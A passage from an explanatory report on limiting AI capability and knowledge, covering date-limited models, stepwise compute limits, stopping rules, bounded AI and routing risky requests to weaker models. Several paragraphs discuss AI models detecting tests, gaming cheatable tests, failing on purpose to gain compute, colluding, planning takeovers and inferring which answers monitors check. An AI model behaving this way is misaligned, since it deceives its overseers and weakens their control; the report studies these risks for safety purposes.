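Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *A Language Model from 1913*. They described historical events to several date-limited models and asked each to explain the event and give its year. Talkie got 34.5% of events before its cutoff right and almost none of the 1,025 events after it. When the researchers ignored the year and accepted any correct further information, Talkie scored 53.3% on events before the cutoff and 0.9% on events after it. Their own model, with a cutoff of 1913, got only 6.2%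 of earlier events right under the strict standard, so its failure on later events is weaker evidence.

The few correct answers seem to come from faulty filtering rather than insight. Luo and colleagues traced their model's knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 to volumes of long-running publications, which the library had dated by each publication's first issue. Talkie had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, and an earlier version could name Franklin Roosevelt's laws. Anyone who withholds a dangerous subject from a model faces the same difficulty, because a correct answer could mean the model worked it out or the filter missed a document.

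These models have inferred little science, although it should be easier to infer than history. *Can AI achieve an "Einstein-style" scientific breakthrough?* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article based on a *Nature* feature, describes a model that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. Hla gave it evidence that later led to quantum theory and relativity, and the thought experiment about a lift that had helped Einstein. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly imitated the scientific language of its time without understanding how the phenomena were related.

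Talkie's makers had some success with a different kind of later knowledge, the modern programming language Python. They showed date-limited models a few example programs and asked for new ones. Given 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved a few, and larger models solved more. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one case, a model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

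Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models fail for a structural reason at discoveries like Einstein's, which require abduction, or inventing a new explanation. Einstein had too few observations for induction, which generalises from many observations. Deduction draws consequences from premises, so it couldn't have given him the premises he started from. Zahavy thinks a modern model could deduce the consequences if given Einstein's assumptions. If so, withholding a scientific idea could stop a model from discovering it, but a single hint that contained the key assumption would let the model work out the rest.

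An experiment on orbits supports part of this view. Zhang reports that Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law, and the model learned a different, wrong law of gravity for each system. An older program, which searched for formulas, did much better on data made for the purpose. Deccan Herald's *Can a computer devise a theory of everything* reports that Max Tegmark and Silviu-Marian Udrescu generated data from 100 equations in a famous physics textbook, and their program recovered all 100. Inferring a law seems to depend on clean data and on searching for a simple rule, not only on general ability.

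None of this shows that the best AI systems of late 2026 would fail Hassabis's test. The models trained on old text are tiny by comparison, and they can't grow much because old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of it, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. In mathematics, where a system needs no observations, AI has already gone beyond its training data. Zhang reports that in May 2026 AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Mullainathan calls this a real conceptual advance, although it combined ideas that were already in the literature.

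### What a model can infer about itself

Developers may also want to keep a model from learning facts about its situation. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models trained only to choose risky options could then report that they were risky. A model can therefore learn about its tendencies without reading a description of them. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Whether a task is a test is a single bit of information, so a few unrealistic details may be enough to reveal it.

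### Which knowledge is likely to stay withheld

How long a secret lasts depends on how many possible answers there are, how much evidence about it remains, and whether the system can check its guesses.

| Withheld knowledge | Example | Likely to stay withheld? |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | A password | Yes, unless it leaks or the system can try many guesses |
| Historical accidents | The words of a language, or the habits of one regulator | Often, if the system hasn't seen closely related facts |
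| Properties of the physical world | Whether a new molecule damages the liver | Only while the system lacks the relevant measurements |
| The identity of something described in detail | A protein without its name | Probably not |
| Whether a task is a test | An unrealistic business scenario | Probably not, if the test differs visibly from real work |
| Mathematics and algorithms | A theorem, or a faster way to sort a list | No, given enough ability and time |

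Dangerous knowledge is often a mixture of these. A method for making a pathogen depends on many laboratory details that nobody could derive from mathematics, but ordinary biology papers contain related facts, and a system that can order experiments could measure the rest. In the drug case, the company could probably hide from the system which officials will review the trial, but it couldn't expect to hide that somebody will, since a system that knows the drug is for people could easily guess that.

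A developer can make some secrets safer by choosing them at random. If a company checks every hundredth answer from its system, the system might guess the pattern. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends picking the answers to check at random, and only after the system has given them. The system may know that people check some of its answers, but it can't work out whether they will check the one it is writing, because that choice hasn't been made yet.

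## How would one choose a limit, and what would it cost?

Fifty draws suited the easy painkiller task because usable molecules were common and harmful ones were rare. A real company rarely knows these rates when it sets a limit. It could base the limit on human ability, raise it gradually until the system succeeds, or use a statistical rule to decide when to stop.

### Human ability as the yardstick

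Trazzi and Yampolskiy reason that people are less likely to lose control of a system that is no more capable than they are, so they propose giving the machine limits like those of the human brain. They estimate the brain's storage at 5 × 10^14 bits, or roughly 60 terabytes, by multiplying about 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each and counting one bit per synapse. But they consider more than 10 gigabytes unsafe for a machine. English Wikipedia took up about 12 gigabytes when they wrote, and a machine that could consult all of it at any time would have direct access to more knowledge than any person. They would also restrict the machine's working memory to two or three items and make it take longer over complicated choices, as people do.

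The storage limit is outdated. A language model with 6.9 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and would exceed the limit, though the same model would fit within it at 4 bits per parameter.

Limiting speed has a similar problem. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite an estimate that the brain performs at most 10^17 operations per second, but they concede that a slower machine could still outthink people. Evolution did not necessarily give the brain the most efficient algorithms, and a machine with better ones would do more with each operation. Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that affordable hardware could probably already support superintelligence.

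Trazzi and Yampolskiy also suggest, with caution, building in human biases such as the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their projects will take. They think this bias would prevent the system from successfully planning a takeover. But the system could still attempt one, and a failed attempt could do a lot of damage.

Even a successful limit of this kind would apply only to a single system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) points out that human abilities, once automated and run at much larger scale and speed, could achieve things that people can't. Human ability is also the wrong level for many tasks. For example, it is more than enough to harm patients with opioids but has not been enough to find a much stronger painkiller that is safe.

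### Raising the limit in steps

The company could instead start with a very low limit and raise it only when the system fails. It could allow one draw, then two new ones, then four, doubling each time until a batch contains a design able to pass the trial, and then take the best design in that batch. On the easy painkiller task, this takes about 14 draws on average and returns a harmful design about 0.14% of the time, compared with 0.5% for best-of-50. The company doesn't need to know in advance how common usable designs are. Doubling also wastes little computation, because the failed batches together use less than the last one.

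This method is safe only if failed attempts are harmless. A useless design on a computer hurts nobody, but an agent working on a live network can do damage even if it fails at its task. Suppose an agent starts with 1,000 tokens and succeeds with about 65 million, after 16 failures. If each failure has a 1% chance of doing damage, the chance that at least one does is about 15%.

Failure can also change how the system behaves. In *PropensityBench*, many agents used the harmful tool only after the safe one had failed. A developer who raises the limit in steps should therefore restart the system from the same state each time, so it doesn't remember its earlier failures. Restarting would also make it harder for a system to fail on purpose to get more computation.

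The steps have to be small enough that ability doesn't jump from too little to far too much. Shah and colleagues assume that general ability will not make large jumps if computing power and research effort grow gradually. This looks reasonable within a single model, since success on AISI's hacking tasks rose gradually with the budget. Switching to a new model can be a much larger step, as it was on AISI's hardest test. On tasks where the harmful solution is the easiest to find, the first success will usually be harmful, however small the steps are.

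### Stopping rules with a guaranteed error rate

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) lets the user choose an acceptable error rate instead of a number of tokens. At each paragraph break in a model's reasoning, a program measures how confident the model would be if it had to answer immediately. The program stops the reasoning if confidence rises above an upper threshold, because the model has probably solved the problem, or if confidence falls below a lower threshold. The lower threshold rises as the model uses up its tokens, so the program eventually stops a model that makes no progress.

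To set a threshold, the program tries many values on a validation set, a collection of problems with known answers. It keeps the values for which

measured error rate + safety margin ≤ acceptable error rate.

The margin allows for chance and shrinks as the validation set grows. With high probability, the true error rate on similar problems will then be acceptable too. Among the values that qualify, the program picks the one that wastes the least computation. The user can set separate rates for stopping with a wrong answer and for giving up on a problem that the model would have solved.

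Wang and colleagues tested this on 1,011 problems from an American mathematics competition, using 50 for validation and repeating the test with 40 random splits. The error rates stayed within the chosen limits with the margin but often exceeded them without it. The limits also held when they set the thresholds on mathematics problems and tested them on science questions. The lower threshold was less reliable when the validation problems needed much less reasoning than the test problems.

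However, the method controls the rate of wrong answers, not harmful ones. If the drug company counted every design that passes the twelve-week trial as correct, that would include the compound that ruins the liver. To control harm, the company would need a validation set in which experts had labelled the harmful designs, and for a rare harm that set would have to be very large. The method also assumes that the error rate moves in only one direction as a threshold changes, which isn't always true of harm. In OpenAI's experiments, one attack worked best against models that did a moderate amount of thinking. Finally, the guarantee applies only to problems like those in the validation set, and an attacker can deliberately choose unusual ones.

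The lower threshold may be more useful for safety than the upper one. Models often take shortcuts after honest attempts fail, so a rule that detects stalled progress might stop an agent before it tries a harmful shortcut. Wang and colleagues suggest using their method to recognise when an agent will fail, but have tested it only on mathematics and science questions.

### The dispute over cost

Shah and colleagues doubt that limiting the amount of optimisation is worth the loss in performance. They think satisficers and quantilizers restrict all of an agent's planning and execution, so the agent gets worse at harmless work as well. They predict this loss but have not measured it, and they acknowledge that most such methods haven't been tried in frontier systems.

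They are more hopeful about limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then a program that has to pass them. Ordinary training rewards the agent for the final result, so it may learn to write tests that are easy to cheat. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues removed this incentive by rewarding the two steps separately. An overseer approves tests that look useful, and the program's later success adds nothing to the reward for writing them. In their experiments this prevented the cheating, even when the overseer would not have noticed it. However, a crude version could leave an agent unable to plan far ahead.

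The Singapore Consensus lists "intelligence-bounded systems" among its research priorities and argues that using weaker models where they suffice would save resources as well as reduce risk. It concedes that methods for avoiding dangerous abilities aren't always reliable or competitive in practice.

These positions are compatible, because Shah and colleagues object to weakening a system on every task, while the Consensus proposes weakening it only where the task allows. The measurements so far suggest that the loss in performance varies widely between tasks. A fairly tight cap would have made almost no difference to performance in AISI's medical conversations, but on its hacking tasks the smaller budget cut the estimated frontier time horizon to a seventh. A similar loss on ordinary software projects would be expensive for a company that sells coding agents.

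Standard performance tests can also exaggerate how much a limit worsens results, or even make an improvement look like a loss. In the drug example, cutting the search from 10,000 draws to 50 lowers the average trial score, because the compounds that ruin the liver score highest. But it raises the share of usable drugs from 37% to 99%.

For agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes "risk budgeting", which sets explicit limits on tool calls, spending or exposure to danger. Such limits typically make an agent more predictable, but they also reduce its independence and make its plans less than optimal. Some customers may prefer this trade-off. A bank, for example, might accept slower work from an agent that can't move more than a fixed sum.

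### Bounded AI

If weakening all of a system's abilities would make it too much less useful, developers could weaken only the abilities that make it dangerous. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a post by Mateusz for the research group Convergence Analysis, develops this idea. It considers what options would remain if people could neither slow AI down nor learn in time how to make arbitrarily strong AI safe. Mateusz proposes a system that can have large effects in one domain but little effect outside it, and that obeys further constraints within the domain. The hope is that there is a "Goldilocks Zone" of abilities, sufficient for the main benefits of superintelligence but insufficient for a catastrophe.

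Developers would have to specify how large the system's effects could be, inside and outside its domain, and how easily people could interrupt them. The less certain developers are about the size of the effects, the more reliably people must be able to interrupt the system.

One of Mateusz's examples is a laboratory assistant that searches for new drugs and tests them on cells or organoids, small pieces of tissue that imitate organs. It needs to understand the scientific literature, search chemicals and design experiments, but it must not be good at persuading people, understanding social dynamics or copying itself to other computers. A person or a conventional program would check each experiment in advance. The assistant would also favour compounds similar to known drugs, because an "overly eager search" could produce a compound with disastrous effects. The drug company could likewise favour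 familiar compounds to avoid ones that ruin the liver, at the risk of missing an unusual drug that works better.

Mateusz offers some evidence that abilities can be separated. AlphaFold is useful to biologists and can't cause a catastrophe on its own. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level questions but couldn't play a perfect game of tic-tac-toe. Such unevenness is a weak basis for a safety plan, because better training can remove it. General training probably raised Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skill despite Moonshot's cuts.

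In some domains, the useful and dangerous abilities are almost the same. Mateusz requires a programming agent to be skilled in software engineering but forbids the ability to introduce vulnerabilities on purpose. Yet a programmer who can recognise and repair a vulnerability can usually create one. Mateusz calls such domains "high-risk" and includes medical research among them. Mateusz also rules out using bounded AI to automate AI safety research as a whole, because people don't understand that field well enough to set the bounds, and leaves open whether the Goldilocks Zone exists.

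Two other papers also support narrow systems, with caveats. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that agents trained on limited data for a single task might be safe to run if those limits make loss of control unlikely enough. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that less capable systems would find it harder to gain and keep power, and so would have more reason to cooperate with people. But it warns that even specialised systems can be very dangerous, and that developers may need to control any inputs that could make a system more capable.

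### Combining limited systems

A company might recover some of the lost ability by combining many limited systems. In 2019, Drexler proposed organising advanced AI as a collection of services, each delivering a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. No single system would need every ability, just as a chemical company needs chemists, engineers and accountants, but none of them has to master the others' work. To connect the services, Drexler suggests representing tasks and services as lists of numbers, with similar ones close together. The system would then send each task to the nearest service. If no suitable service existed, another service would build one.

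Drexler expects competition to keep the services narrow. A service that uses computation for anything besides its task is slower and more expensive than its rivals, so developers will tend to remove the excess. Developers can also control what information each service receives, and use independent services to check one another's work. These measures make it harder for a service to pursue a plan of its own. They don't correct a flawed score, though, so even a drug-design service with no spare capacity could find the compound that ruins the liver.

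The drug example shows how combining limited systems can undo their limits. Suppose 200 copies of the system each draw 50 designs and return the best one, which is harmful 0.5% of the time. If a manager then keeps the highest-scoring of the 200 results, the whole arrangement is exactly best-of-10,000, and it returns a harmful design 63% of the time, even though every copy stayed within its limit and none conspired. If the manager instead picked one of the 200 results at random, the risk would stay at 0.5%. The company therefore has to limit the whole arrangement, including the final selection.

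Drexler warned more generally in 2015 that limiting what each specialist knows can't ensure safety by itself, because people could combine specialists into a system whose abilities are effectively unlimited. The 2019 report repeats the concern and predicts that some combinations will behave in unexpected ways, though it describes this as easier to manage than a single AI that rewrites itself. It also states that there is "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents, and that advanced services would make such agents easier to build. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* adds the possibility of collusion between narrow systems, which a limit on each one wouldn't prevent.

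### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

Anthropic has used a more selective limit. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Fable 5 answered the rest with its full ability, so the limit disadvantaged only a minority of customers.

A developer might prefer to send only flagged requests to a weaker model, rather than limit everyone, because few users would get weaker answers. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are dangerous, and that a filter catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then sends 95 dangerous requests and 999 harmless ones to the weaker model, or about 1.1% of all requests. More than 90% of the flagged requests are harmless, but the people who sent them still get an answer, which they wouldn't if the filter refused those requests.

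The arrangement protects people only if the weaker model is weak enough and the filter detects the danger. As models improve, a company's weaker model may become as capable as the strong model the company once restricted. The Singapore Consensus also notes that requests that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination, so a filter that checks them one at a time may miss the danger.

Routing also does little to prevent harm the user didn't ask for. A request for a better painkiller looks harmless, so a filter for dangerous requests would leave it with the strongest model, which could find the compound that ruins the liver. To prevent this, the developer would have to route requests according to what the model might do with them, which is much harder to judge than whether the user is asking for something dangerous.

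Routing changes which model answers but doesn't limit how long that model can reason. Developers offer limits on reasoning, but customers mostly use them to control cost and speed. There is no clear public example of a developer capping a frontier model's reasoning for safety.

### The commercial pressure

A limit that makes an AI safer sometimes also saves money. Customers who ask for a summary don't want to pay for millions of tokens, and a company can reduce its costs by sending simple requests to a small model. Drexler thinks commercial incentives favour limited services more generally, because customers pay for results and don't need a fully general agent to get them.

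Limiting an AI conflicts with commercial incentives when tasks are difficult, because more time and knowledge then produce results that customers will pay for. Mateusz expects the leading companies to keep developing the most profitable abilities and to adopt only the safety measures they need to stay profitable in the short term. The post also mentions an old objection to "tool AI", systems that advise people but don't act. In many fields, agents that act on their own are more useful, so whoever controls a tool has a reason to turn it into an agent. Vague rules make this easier, because a company can follow their wording while defeating their purpose.

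A company that limits its system alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Moonshot's cuts, for example, put Kimi K3.1 Pro slightly behind a rival from DeepSeek on the hacking test. This probably did little harm to Moonshot's sales, because few ordinary customers buy a model for its ability to exploit software flaws. Giving up a similar amount of programming ability would hurt sales much more.

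Shah and colleagues call for wider agreement on safety standards, to prevent competition from causing a "race to the bottom". Mateusz suggests that governments could require developers of high-risk applications to specify the limits on their systems' abilities and explain how they will keep each system within its domain. A common rule would reduce the disadvantage for careful companies. But a commenter on the post points out that convincing the leading companies isn't enough, because many others will eventually be able to build powerful systems.
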